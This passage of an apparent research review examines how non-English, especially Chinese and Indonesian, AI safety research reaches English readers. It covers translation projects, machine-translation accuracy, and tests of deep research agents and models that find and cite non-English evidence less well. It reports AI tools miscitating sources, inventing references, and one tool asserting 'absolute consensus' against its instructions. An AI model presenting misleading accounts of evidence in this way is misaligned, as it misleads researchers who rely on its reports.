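| White paper on AI standards (2018 edition) | January 24, 2018 | May 12, 2020 | nearly 28 months |

Some of the delay occurs before translation can begin. China completed the final version of the training-data standard in April 2025, but by that December CSET had still not seen a public copy of the full text. English readers therefore had only an outdated draft. According to CSET, China's standards body now often waits months before releasing the full text of new generative AI standards.

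Safe AI Forum's *China AI Bulletin* comes out every two weeks and lists five regular subjects: technical safety papers, new models, Chinese regulation, international governance, and export controls and economic policy. Its writers follow government filings, standards, company releases and industry news, but do not mention journals among their sources. Chinese groups seem to post most of their experiments in English, so the bulletin's coverage of papers may be most useful for pointing foreigners to work they could already read.

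Chinese writing is hard to follow from abroad because there is so much of it and foreigners don't know the main outlets, according to ETO's *Introducing Scout*. Scout is an online service that summarises selected Chinese articles on science and technology. A language model drafts each summary, one editor checks it against the original and a second editor reviews the result. Only one of the 13 sources ETO lists for Scout is an academic journal, the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*. The editors reject articles that only explain a subject or report foreign developments, unless the articles add something about China. This rule makes sense for readers who want Chinese news, but it would probably exclude a Chinese review that mainly covers English papers on language model risks.

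The China Association for Science and Technology runs a project that translates long abstracts of journal articles between Chinese and English and makes them free to read. For 2025 the project selected 4,038 abstracts from 292 journals, according to CNPIEC Kexin's *2025 Bilingual Communication Project for Chinese STM Journals*. The company has published 12,659 abstracts in total. Chinese-language science journals publish nearly a million articles a year, so the 2025 selection covers no more than about 0.4% of them, and only some of the selected articles will concern AI. Still, a long abstract can help a foreign researcher decide whether an article is worth translating in full.

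### Indonesian, Japanese and Spanish

No newsletter or project appears to translate Indonesian or Spanish safety research into English regularly, although a small volunteer effort could easily go unnoticed. Some organisations write about Southeast Asia in English, including AI Safety Indonesia in its newsletter. Brookings' *AI Safety Governance, The Southeast Asian Way* describes a report on AI policy in 11 countries, including Indonesia. The report's recommendations came partly from six roundtables that AI Safety Asia held in the region. These publications are useful for studying policy, but they don't replace translations of the chatbot tests in Indonesian journals.

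Japan is slightly better served. A volunteer publishes unofficial English translations of Japanese guidelines and handbooks on AI and digital policy, and Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) issues an annual report in English. As with Chinese, the material that gets into English is mostly about policy.

### International panels

International panels offer another route, because members can tell the writers about work they would never have found in a database. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarises the evidence on advanced AI, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Its advisory panel had one nominee each from the United Nations, the OECD, the European Union and 29 countries, including China, Indonesia, Japan, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Kenya.

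The panel gave technical feedback, but the writing team had full control of the content. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers, and two senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, came from Tsinghua University. None of the named writers or senior advisers came from an Indonesian institution. Chinese researchers therefore had more chances than Indonesian researchers to bring in work from their own country.

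All 92 works numbered 62 to 153 in Bengio and colleagues' reference list are in English, and about half are arXiv preprints. They include Chinese research, such as DeepSeek's report on its V3 model and a survey of AI agents in *Science China Information Sciences*, a Chinese journal that publishes in English.

A run of 92 English references is not unusual. Pradier and colleagues found that about 1.1% of references in science as a whole were to works in other languages, or about one in 92. If the 92 were a random sample and the true share were 3.2%, the chance of finding none would be about 5% (0.968⁹² ≈ 0.05), so a share much above 3% would be unlikely. But these references are consecutive and mainly concern how companies build AI models and what the models can do. References on regulation or jobs might include more work in other languages. Nobody appears to have published a count of the full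 list.

Chinese organisations had a larger part in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Concordia AI supplied one of the three lead writers. Its head, Brian Tse, sat on the steering committee with Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, and other contributors came from CAICT, Alibaba, Huawei and Ant Group. A companion report on AI agents describes Chinese governance rules alongside those of the United States, Singapore and the European Union. No contributor came from an Indonesian institution. The contributors agreed on research priorities, but someone would still have to collect and translate the relevant studies.

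### Western essays in Chinese

Western writing on AI safety often gets into Chinese much faster than Chinese work gets into English. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI. AI Era, an account with millions of followers on the Chinese platform WeChat, summarised it within a day. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) draws on 61 mainland Chinese sources about this essay and three others, collected by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

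| Essay | Subject | Chinese articles | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | How states might deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *Situational Awareness* | Keeping the American lead in AI | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *AI 2027* | A race between the United States and China | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | The main risks of powerful AI | More than 20 | Over 1 million |

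The readership figures are rough estimates from view counts, and the same person may have read several of the articles. About 85% of the sources took no position on the essays. The fellow describes this coverage as serious and sympathetic engagement, but a neutral summary may mean only that an editor expected the subject to attract readers.

Chinese readers often got altered versions of the four essays. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* but 18% for Amodei's essay. The financial news provider Wall Street News published an almost complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party's name with "large state entities".

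Writers and editors probably made most of these cuts themselves, since the original essays are freely available in China and some sources discussed the rivalry openly. Some may have avoided a sensitive subject, and others may have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. Someone who relied on these versions could get an accurate account of the danger of losing control of AI and still misunderstand what the essay's author wanted governments to do.

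The comparison with CSET is not entirely fair, because summarising a popular essay is easier than translating a technical standard. But Chinese technology media companies also compete for a large audience that reads foreign writing on AI, while the English newsletters have no comparable market for Chinese journal articles.

Translations alone may not be enough, even for a willing audience. Contributors to a forum discussion, *The best AI safety introductions for Japanese speakers*, doubted that more machine translation would help the field in Japan, where anyone can already translate a page in a web browser. One thought human translations might help. Another saw a greater need for writing that explains why British and American views on AI matter in Japan.

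### How accurate machine translation is

Recent tests suggest that language models translate most research prose well but can fail badly on unfamiliar technical terms. In *Science Across Languages*, Kleidermacher (2025) translated papers from several disciplines into 28 languages. A model wrote questions about each original, then answered them using only the translation, getting 95.9% right on average. Fifteen researchers also read their own papers translated into their native languages and consistently found the translations accurate.

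At that rate, a reader who looked up 50 details in a translated paper would get about two of them wrong, although some of the errors may have come from the model that answered the questions. The model may also have written too few questions about the subtle points that translators most often get wrong. And the researchers checked translations into their own languages, while an English-speaking safety researcher needs translations into English.

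*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested language models on two texts by Galen, a physician who wrote in ancient Greek. Experts scored the translations out of 100. The models averaged 95.2 on a text that explains ideas in ordinary prose, but it already had two published English translations, which may have been in the models' training data. They averaged 79.9 on a text about drugs that nobody had translated before. Two passages packed with technical terms lowered that average because their translations went disastrously wrong. The other passages scored within four points of the first text.

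Models are trained on far more modern Chinese than ancient Greek, so they should translate a Chinese safety paper better. But safety researchers often coin names for new attacks and defences, and a paper full of such terms might cause the same kind of failure. A high average score is weak evidence that any one difficult passage was translated correctly. A reader with limited time to check a translation should probably start with the passages that have the most unfamiliar terms.

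*CRITICS* (2026), a project on translating scholarly texts between English and Lithuanian, Basque, French or German, notes that earlier findings came from benchmark data instead of real scholarly texts, and plans more realistic tests. It also plans tools to preserve citations, equations and computer code. This matters for technical safety papers because losing a minus sign can do as much harm as mistranslating a word.

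### A translation that reverses a finding

In an article translated in ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* (early 2024), a professional translator describes a small error with a large effect. Someone online had cited the abstract of a research paper as proof that growing up with two languages delays children's speech. The abstract reported "limited evidence" that bilingual children develop speech more slowly than monolingual children.

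In academic English, "limited evidence" usually means that the evidence is too scarce or unreliable to support the claim. Google Translate and ChatGPT both produced a Chinese sentence meaning that there was evidence for the claim, with some limits. It read smoothly, and every word had a plausible equivalent in the original, but it made a claim the researchers had not established look like one they had established with reservations.

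The same mistake could distort a review of safety research. Suppose ten studies test whether a training method removes hidden triggers from a model. Six find that it fails, and four report "limited evidence" that it works. A reviewer who read those four in a faulty translation might count them in favour of the method, when none of the ten studies supports it. Today's models probably translate this phrase better than those of early 2024. But errors in a fluent translation are hard to notice, and a reader who doesn't know the original language cannot check for them.

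Translators from Chinese into English also have to choose between shades of meaning, and not only with 安全. CAICT's 2025 report lists 价值对齐失效 as an unknown risk, and ChinAI translates the phrase as "value alignment lapses". The last two characters, 失效, can also mean "failure", which sounds more serious and less temporary. A researcher who searched the translation for "alignment failure" would not find the passage.

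### Translation in systematic reviews

Reviewers in medicine and other fields have used machine translation, but until recently most relied on people. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* covers 2,271 reviews on health, social policy and the environment. Reviewers translated studies from other languages for 584 of them, and reported using human translators in 482 and electronic tools in only 93. For most of the other 1,687 reviews, it was unclear whether the reviewers had restricted the languages they covered.

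Plans for scoping reviews, which map the research on a subject without necessarily combining its results, also tend to rely on the reviewers' own language skills. *Language inclusion intentions in scoping reviews* found 97 plans that explained how the team would deal with other languages. Of these, 72 proposed using the reviewers' own skills, 30 mentioned machine translation and 11 mentioned hiring translators, with some plans combining methods. A team that relies on its own skills will include the languages its members know, so a group of English and Spanish speakers might miss everything in Chinese.

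Reviewers have had mixed results using machine translation on Chinese papers. *Physical rehabilitation approaches for the recovery of function and mobility following stroke*, a 2025 review, used Google Translate on sections of Chinese papers. A Chinese speaker on the review team checked a random 10% of the data taken from those papers and found no serious errors. But *Design, methods and populations of the CURV-24 study* found that AI tools translated Chinese and Persian reports poorly, and its team asked native speakers for help. The team's main tool was DeepL, chosen because it could translate a whole PDF at once. The two teams used different tools on different documents, which may explain why their results differed.

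For *Evidence for Electrocardiographic Patterns Identifying Acute Coronary Occlusion* (2026), reviewers had two Claude models translate five studies separately and found no difference that would have affected the data they extracted. Comparing translations is an easy way to catch random slips, but two models from one company may share training data and make the same mistake. A bilingual reader, or at least a model from another company, would be a more independent check.

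Having a model extract the data is riskier than having it translate. According to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, single models were about 80% accurate at extracting data from medical studies. They did better on simple facts, such as where a study took place, than on outcomes and design. When GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were used together, the answers they agreed on were 94% accurate. Performance fell markedly on texts in languages other than English. Newer models should do better, but the drop suggests that accuracy on English papers is a poor guide to accuracy on Chinese ones.

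Good figures on cost seem to be lacking. A model can translate a paper in minutes, so most of the expense probably lies in paying someone who reads both languages to check the result. Checking only a sample saves money but can miss rare errors. Suppose five out of 100 translated papers contain a serious mistake, and a bilingual reader checks ten at random. The reader has about a 58% chance of missing all five. The clean 10% sample in the stroke review is therefore reassuring about common errors but weak evidence about rare ones. A reviewer of safety research could have a better chance of catching important errors by checking every study that would change the conclusion and sampling the rest.

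### AI help for authors

Translation would matter less if authors wrote in English from the start, and language models have made that easier. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They compared abstracts from before 2023 with GPT-3.5 rewrites of them, and used the differences in wording to detect probable AI help in later abstracts. They then measured how authors' output changed after the first sign of such help, relative to the output of similar authors who showed none.

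| Repository | All authors with signs of AI help | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +36.2% | +43.0% | +23.7% |
| bioRxiv (biology) | +52.9% | +89.3% | |
| SSRN (social science and law) | +59.8% | +88.9% | +46.2% |

The pattern is consistent with AI helping most where writing in English was hardest. But Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove AI caused the increases, since authors may start using it when they have more to publish. They also used names and institutions to infer who was likely to be a native English speaker. They left the core AI subjects out of this analysis, so the figures do not cover most technical safety research.

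More papers do not necessarily mean more papers worth reading. Among preprints without signs of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed venue, but the reverse was true among preprints with such signs. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that if editors can no longer use prose to help judge a paper, they will fall back on the author's reputation and institution. That would hurt an unknown researcher at an Indonesian university, who may have used AI to overcome a language barrier.

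*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) studied 5.6 million English-language publications from 2021 to 2024 by authors in non-English-speaking countries. Papers with signs of AI help had moved closer to American scientific style than other papers had. The link was strongest for teams from a single country whose language is very different from English, and for papers in lower-impact journals. These groups could include many authors in China and Indonesia. But all the publications were already indexed in Scopus, so the result cannot show whether authors had moved from local journals to English-language journals in Scopus.

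Many researchers have work in other languages that they could translate into English. *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap* studied researchers, mainly in biology, and found that non-native English speakers in the early and middle stages of their careers had published more than native speakers when papers in all languages were counted. Counting only English papers would have underestimated their output.

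Nobody appears to have measured whether AI help is drawing work out of regional journals. English papers could replace articles in local journals or add to them. Suppose an Indonesian lecturer publishes three articles a year in Indonesian and one in English, and AI makes it possible to write two more. English output would triple without any loss to regional journals if the lecturer kept writing three in Indonesian. But if the lecturer also moved two of those three into English, English output would rise to five and Indonesian output would fall to one. A database that covers only English would show growth in both cases.

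Indonesian lecturers may keep publishing in national journals for promotion credit even if writing in English becomes easy, and many could switch to English without leaving those journals. A study that followed the same authors on Garuda and in Scopus before and after 2023 could show how many have changed language, venue or both.

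## What AI literature tools find and cite

Translation and AI writing assistance make more papers readable in English, but researchers still have to find them. AI literature tools now do some of the searching. The most elaborate are deep research agents, language models that search repeatedly, read what they find and write an answer with citations. Many of these models can read Chinese, so they could bring papers from little-read venues to people who know only English. But in tests published in 2026, agents found much less evidence when it was in another language, and models cited it less accurately even when they had the text.

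### From a question to a citation

An AI literature tool searches an index of records or full texts. A language model turns the user's question into queries, and a retriever ranks the indexed documents against each query. The model then reads the top results, writes an answer and cites sources for its statements. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) warns that a bias in how the model filters the retrieved documents can steer what researchers read without their noticing, since they see only the final list.

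| Stage | What happens | How a Chinese or Indonesian paper can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Index | The tool's database collects records | It has no record of the paper, or only a title |
| Retriever | A program ranks documents against the query | English documents match better and fill the top places |
| Language model | The model writes queries, then opens and reads results | It searches only in English, meets a paywall or misreads the text |
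| Citation | The model attaches a source to each statement | It cites an English document on the same subject instead |

Published tools search different databases. Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*, surveyed 34 peer-reviewed papers on using language models to find or screen literature. Their examples include:

- RefAI turns a question into keywords for PubMed, then ranks the results by citations and journal impact as well as relevance.
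- LITERAS also searches PubMed, but divides the work among four agents. The last one sends the search back for another attempt if too few articles pass the checks.
- LitChat writes queries for Web of Science, Scopus or Semantic Scholar.
- GPTscholar queries DBLP, a bibliography of computer science.

None of these databases is a national one such as CNKI or Garuda. Four of the 14 papers on general literature search and recommendation reported no measurement of how well their systems retrieved papers. The survey excluded papers in languages other than English, so it could have missed tools that Chinese researchers describe only in Chinese.

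### What a tool can reach

However capable its model, a tool can find only part of the relevant research if its index is incomplete. A simple product gives the limit:

*share of relevant papers found = share in the index × share of those that the tool retrieves*

A better model or retriever can find more of the relevant articles in a database, but it cannot find articles the database lacks. OpenAlex, for example, holds only about 9% of the articles in China's core technology journals. A tool that searched only OpenAlex and retrieved half of the relevant articles there would find about 4.5 of every 100 relevant articles in those journals, and with perfect retrieval it would find about nine. A better agent could find more by searching another database, such as CNKI's overseas site, but only if the site allows automated access.

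Even when an index has a record of a paper, a tool may be unable to get its text. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, could try to extract the full text of only 4,766 of its 18,574 papers, about a quarter.

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, measured how much access matters. Schultz had already collected 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The team asked five AI tools to find articles containing that phrase. Two of the tools, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents that run on the user's computer and can use its browser. The team ran these two again after logging in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions.

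| Tool | Articles found, out of 102 | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's web interface | 7 | |

Together the five tools found 57 articles in the first round. Gemini reported finding 35 but named only 16, so the 19 it didn't name may have included some of the other 45 articles. The login made a far bigger difference to the number of articles found than the choice of tool had. With the login, Claude Code went from well behind Codex to almost level with it, using the same model and instructions as before.

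Barriers other than subscriptions also kept articles from being found. The American Meteorological Society's website refused automated requests from Claude Code but accepted them from Codex. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles and Codex found eight, although the society makes its articles free after a year. Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183 results for the phrase, while Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11. One British journal's articles from before about 2005 are online only as scanned images, so a text search could not find the phrase inside them.

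A safety researcher looking for Chinese work could meet the same barriers, though the test did not compare languages. A British university login gives access to Chinese journals only if the library pays for a service such as CNKI. An agent that reads only English abstracts could also miss an experiment that a Chinese article describes in its main text.

Anyone can test a tool by choosing ten relevant articles from CNKI or Garuda and searching for each by its original title, then its English title, then its subject. If the tool cannot find an article by either title, it probably has no access to the record. If it finds the article by title but not by subject, the problem is more likely the query or the ranking.

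### Matching words and matching meaning

Older search systems such as BM25, a standard method that researchers still use for comparison, score a document higher when it contains the words in the query. An English query for "value alignment" has no words in common with a Chinese text about 价值对齐, so BM25 cannot match them unless a program first translates one of them.

A poor translation can hide a document from a word search. In *NeuCLIRTech*, Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) show a Chinese chemistry abstract that Google Translate put into English in 2023. One of its keywords, the Chinese name of the drug droxidopa, came out as "Koshidaba", so searching the translated keywords for "droxidopa" would miss the abstract. Searching the title would find it, but only because the Chinese title gave the drug's name in Latin letters.

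Newer retrievers match texts by meaning. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists even if they are in different languages. The retriever converts the query in the same way and returns the documents whose numbers are closest. This could help with 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security", because the embedding reflects the surrounding text as well as the word. An article on aligning models with human values might match a query about AI safety even if its English title uses the word "security".

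Lawrie and colleagues tested such retrievers on 396,209 abstracts from 1,980 Chinese journals. Graduate students and a postdoctoral researcher who knew both Chinese and a scientific field wrote the search topics in English and translated them. They then judged which abstracts they would want to read for the background section of a paper. The final collection has 110 queries and 35,962 judgments.

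Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a system puts the most useful documents near the top of its first 20 results. The best retriever, an embedding model called Qwen3-8B, scored 0.480 with Chinese queries and 0.472 with English ones, a drop of less than 2%. But another multilingual retriever that had done well on Chinese news did worse than BM25 on these abstracts, so doing well on ordinary text is weak evidence that a retriever will do well on research.

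The collection also contained only Chinese abstracts, so the retrievers never had to rank a Chinese paper against English papers on the same subject, as they would in a real search. A Chinese safety article could be the best Chinese match for a query and still rank 200th in a mixed index.

### A test with translated evidence

*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whole agents in a collection where English documents competed with documents in other languages. Its benchmark, XBCP, released in June 2026, adapts BrowseComp-Plus, an English benchmark with 830 difficult questions and a fixed set of documents. Each question has about six supporting documents on average, and the collection also contains documents that look relevant but do not support the answer.

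Lu and colleagues kept the questions and expected answers in English and used GPT-5.4 to translate the supporting documents into 11 languages: Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. In one version of the test, all the supporting documents for a question were in one assigned language. In the other, they were spread at random across these languages and English. The misleading documents stayed in English in both versions.

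The test covered four agents, each with at least two retrievers. The table shows the share of questions each agent answered correctly with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the retriever that gave the best overall result.

| Agent | English evidence | Evidence spread across 12 languages | One assigned language per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.70% | 48.80% | 42.29% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.55% | 18.19% | 17.95% |
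| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.07% | 14.58% | 15.18% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.89% | 12.05% | 11.93% |

The best pairing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with this retriever, answered 42.29% of questions correctly when each question's evidence was in one assigned language, a drop of more than 22 percentage points. Its evidence recall, the share of supporting documents that appeared anywhere in its search results, fell from 72.77% to 53.82%. English was the assigned language for 70 of the questions. Without those, the pairing answered about 301 of 760 correctly, or 39.6%.

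All four agents lost 20 to 23 points, but this was a smaller share of the strongest agent's score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 65% of its original accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B kept 36%. Newer and stronger models may lose proportionally less, though four agents are too few to establish a trend.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly answered 51% of the questions with Chinese evidence and 71% of those whose evidence was left in English. Its accuracy was 58% for German, 23% for Zulu and 20% for Japanese. Each language had its own set of only 69 or 70 questions, so chance alone could move the Chinese figure by about 12 points in either direction.

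When it searched with BM25, which matches words, the same agent found 69% of the supporting documents for the English questions but only 3.4% for the Chinese ones. An English-speaking researcher should therefore be wary of any tool that matches only words, unless it also searches in translation.

More searching did not close the gap. At high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B made almost 29 searches per question and answered 15.18% correctly when the evidence was in the assigned languages. At low effort, it reached the same accuracy on the English documents with about two searches per question. Adding the agent's own reasoning notes to each query raised its accuracy at medium effort from 11.93% to 14.60%.

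Research originally written in Chinese might be harder or easier to find than these translations. Bilingual experts rated the translations highly, with Chinese averaging 4.82 out of 5 for accuracy, but a web page translated from English may keep names and ideas that an English query matches easily, which a Chinese paper about Chinese institutions may lack. The questions were also puzzles with short answers, not requests for a survey of research. Lu and colleagues ran each combination only once and did not include Indonesian.

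### Failures of search and failures of use

An agent can give a wrong answer because it never finds the evidence or because it misinterprets it. To separate these causes, Lu and colleagues gave three of the agents every supporting document directly. They did not run this test on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the best pairing has no such breakdown. "Other languages" in the table means one assigned language per question.

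| Agent | Agent searches: English | Agent searches: other languages | All evidence supplied: English | All evidence supplied: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.55% | 17.95% | 93.86% | 89.16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.07% | 15.18% | 94.70% | 85.28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.89% | 11.93% | 90.36% | 77.59% |

The change of language lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score by 20.6 points when it had to search, but by only 4.7 points when it had all the documents. Finding the evidence was therefore the larger problem. Subtracting one loss from the other would not isolate the effect of search, because an agent that finds half the evidence has a harder reading task than one that has all of it.

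The difference was especially clear for Chinese. Given all the documents, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B correctly answered 64 of the 70 questions with Chinese evidence and 65 of the 70 with English evidence. When it had to search, it correctly answered only 11 of the Chinese questions and 30 of the English ones. A researcher who already has a Chinese safety paper could get good answers about it from a suitable model, but the same model might never find the paper.

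Reading was a more serious problem for GPT-OSS-20B, which lost 12.8 points of accuracy even when given all the evidence. To test whether mixing languages was lowering its accuracy, Lu and colleagues also put the instructions and questions into the language of the evidence. Accuracy fell by another 5.9 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 5.4 for GPT-OSS-120B, so both seem to follow instructions better in English.

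The agents' citations also became less reliable. The share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's citations that pointed to supporting documents fell from 86% with English evidence to 71% with evidence in the assigned languages. The gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy widened from about 12 to 19 points. Users would therefore have had less reason to trust its answers and more difficulty telling which ones were wrong.

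In the same setting, GPT-OSS-120B gave 248 answers that included citations but did not cite a supporting document. For 164 of them, the agent's searches had found no supporting document, and it cited related English documents instead. For the other 84, it had found at least one supporting document but cited other documents. A reader who knows only English could easily take the first kind of answer as a sign that no relevant work exists in other languages.

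### Citing English documents

Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, measured how a document's language affects whether a model cites it. They removed the search problem by giving the models all the relevant documents, and proceeded in five steps:

1. They took 270 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with relevant English documents that people had gathered.
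2. They used Google Translate to put the documents into eight other languages.
3. They had OpenAI's model o3 write an English answer to each question from the English documents, with citations to numbered sources.
4. They checked the citations with three other models and a program that tests whether one text supports another. This left 792 statements with a single, verified source.
5. They showed each statement to six open-weight models, followed by an opening bracket, and recorded which source number each model predicted next.

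Only the correct document changed language. The question, the statement and the other documents all stayed in English. For a language *ℓ*, the measure is:

*Acc(ℓ) = statements for which the model predicts the correct source when that source is in ℓ ÷ all statements*

*Δ(ℓ) = Acc(ℓ) − Acc(English)*

A negative Δ means the model cites the document less accurately in that language than in English. Llama 3.3 70B predicted the correct source 85.9% of the time when the source was in English and 74.1% when it was in Chinese. So Δ(Chinese) = 74.1 − 85.9 = −11.8 percentage points, or about 93 fewer correct citations out of 792. The same model's accuracy fell by 8.5 points for French and 18.6 for Swahili.

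All six models scored 7.5 to 13.7 points lower with Chinese documents than with English ones. Even the two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, lost 13.4 and 9.5 points. The gap between the languages was largest when the correct document was in the middle of the list.

In a second experiment, Ki and colleagues gave the models one relevant and one irrelevant document for each of 231 questions. Compared with when both documents were in English, accuracy was lower when only the irrelevant document was in English and higher when only the relevant one was. The models were therefore more likely to cite the irrelevant document when it was in English.

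Ki and colleagues call this a language preference, but weaker understanding could produce the same results. A model that reads Chinese less well may fail to recognise a relevant Chinese document and easily dismiss an irrelevant one. Ki and colleagues found no meaningful link between the English preference and translation quality, which makes bad translations an unlikely explanation but does not rule out weaker understanding. Either way, a Chinese paper would lose citations to English ones.

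The language of the question also affects the results. Ki and colleagues repeated the test with questions in each of the eight languages. In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the correct document was in the language of the question and the others were in English. So a researcher might get more citations of Chinese-language papers by asking the question again in Chinese. But the GPT-OSS models in XBCP answered less accurately when everything was in a language other than English, so it seems safer to compare the two answers than to rely on the Chinese one.

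The six models are older and mostly smaller than the ones in current research products. The documents were machine-translated texts about everyday questions, and Indonesian was again missing. The gap in today's tools could be much larger or smaller.

### A bias towards well-known papers

A paper in a little-read venue may also be overlooked because few people have cited it. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, March 2026) audited ten models that had to supply academic references without searching. The models produced 69,557 references in four fields, one of which was AI and language processing. Naser looked for each reference in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and confirmed 40,529. Naser counted the rest as fabricated, and they made up between 11.4% and 56.8% of the references, depending on the model.

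The real references were mostly to heavily cited papers. Their median citation count ranged from 359 to 1,132 across the models, while the medians for the fields were between 50 and 100. Between 77% and 92% of each model's real references were free to read, compared with about 50% to 55% of published research. Free and widely discussed papers probably appear more often in the models' training data.

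Part of this bias came from the questions. Naser asked for references that were "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational", and a person given the same request would also choose highly cited papers. A request for every study on a narrow question might return less famous papers, though perhaps also more invented references.

The audit could not fairly assess references to Chinese or Indonesian journals, because it would count a correctly recalled article as fabricated if none of the three databases held it. Another model searched the web for 75 supposedly fabricated references and found eight. Naser also reports that Mugaanyi and others found fabrication rates above 80% for questions about lower-income countries. They checked references through Crossref, and many Indonesian journals cannot afford DOIs, so some of the "fabrications" in such studies may be real articles.

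Naser found that agreement between models is a good sign that a reference exists. Of the titles that three or more models produced, 95.6% could be confirmed, compared with only 16.5% of those that a single model produced. Keeping only the references that several models produce is therefore a sensible defence against invented ones, but it would also remove any real, obscure article that only one model produced. A reviewer looking for neglected work should check such references in a national database before deleting them.

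In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a more encouraging result about scholars' countries. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4, a model from Tsinghua University, for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI. All three named a slightly higher proportion of scholars from developing countries than appeared in a reference list of leading scholars, but the difference was not statistically significant. They counted every country below the top category of the Human Development Index as developing, including China and Indonesia.

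This result is more about well-known people than neglected papers. Tian and colleagues treated any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false, which would exclude nearly everything in a little-read venue. A model could also recommend many Chinese scholars for their English conference papers without listing a single article in Chinese.

The two studies also seem to disagree about citation counts. Tian and colleagues found that the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than the papers on their reference list, although their abstract describes a tendency to recommend highly cited work. They had built that list largely from the most cited papers in each area, so a model's recommendations can easily have fewer citations than the listed papers and still have far more than an ordinary paper.

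Tools that search may suffer less from this bias than models that answer from memory, but the model still has to choose among the results. He tested such choices by giving four models lists of real references with invented male or female author names. When men were the majority in larger lists, most of the models chose a disproportionate number of references with male names. The effect was weaker when women were the majority. The experiment covered only gender, but if something similar happened with language, a few Chinese papers among dozens of English ones would be at a disadvantage.

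### From citation to evidence

A tool can find and cite a paper yet misjudge how much it contributes. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full texts of all 102 weather articles and asked which ones discussed the Spanish plume substantially. All three picked out the 18 that did. But Claude Code also picked 40% of the 84 articles that only mentioned it in passing, NotebookLM picked 77% and Codex picked 79%.

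The same three tools then wrote summaries of the research. NotebookLM wrote that there was "absolute consensus" on one point, although the instructions had forbidden calling anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. One summary described the plume as warm and moist, an error that also appears in several of the articles. The original definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer.

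A tool that made these errors when reviewing safety research from regional journals could easily count one borrowed argument many times, in which case better retrieval would add references but no new evidence.

The tools were much better at copying text than at judging it. When Al Kalbani and colleagues asked for a table with one row per article, including a quotation and page number, every quotation from Codex and Claude Code matched the article word for word. A program can check such a table. For Chinese articles, the table could include the original sentence beside its translation, so a bilingual colleague could check the important passages without reading every paper.
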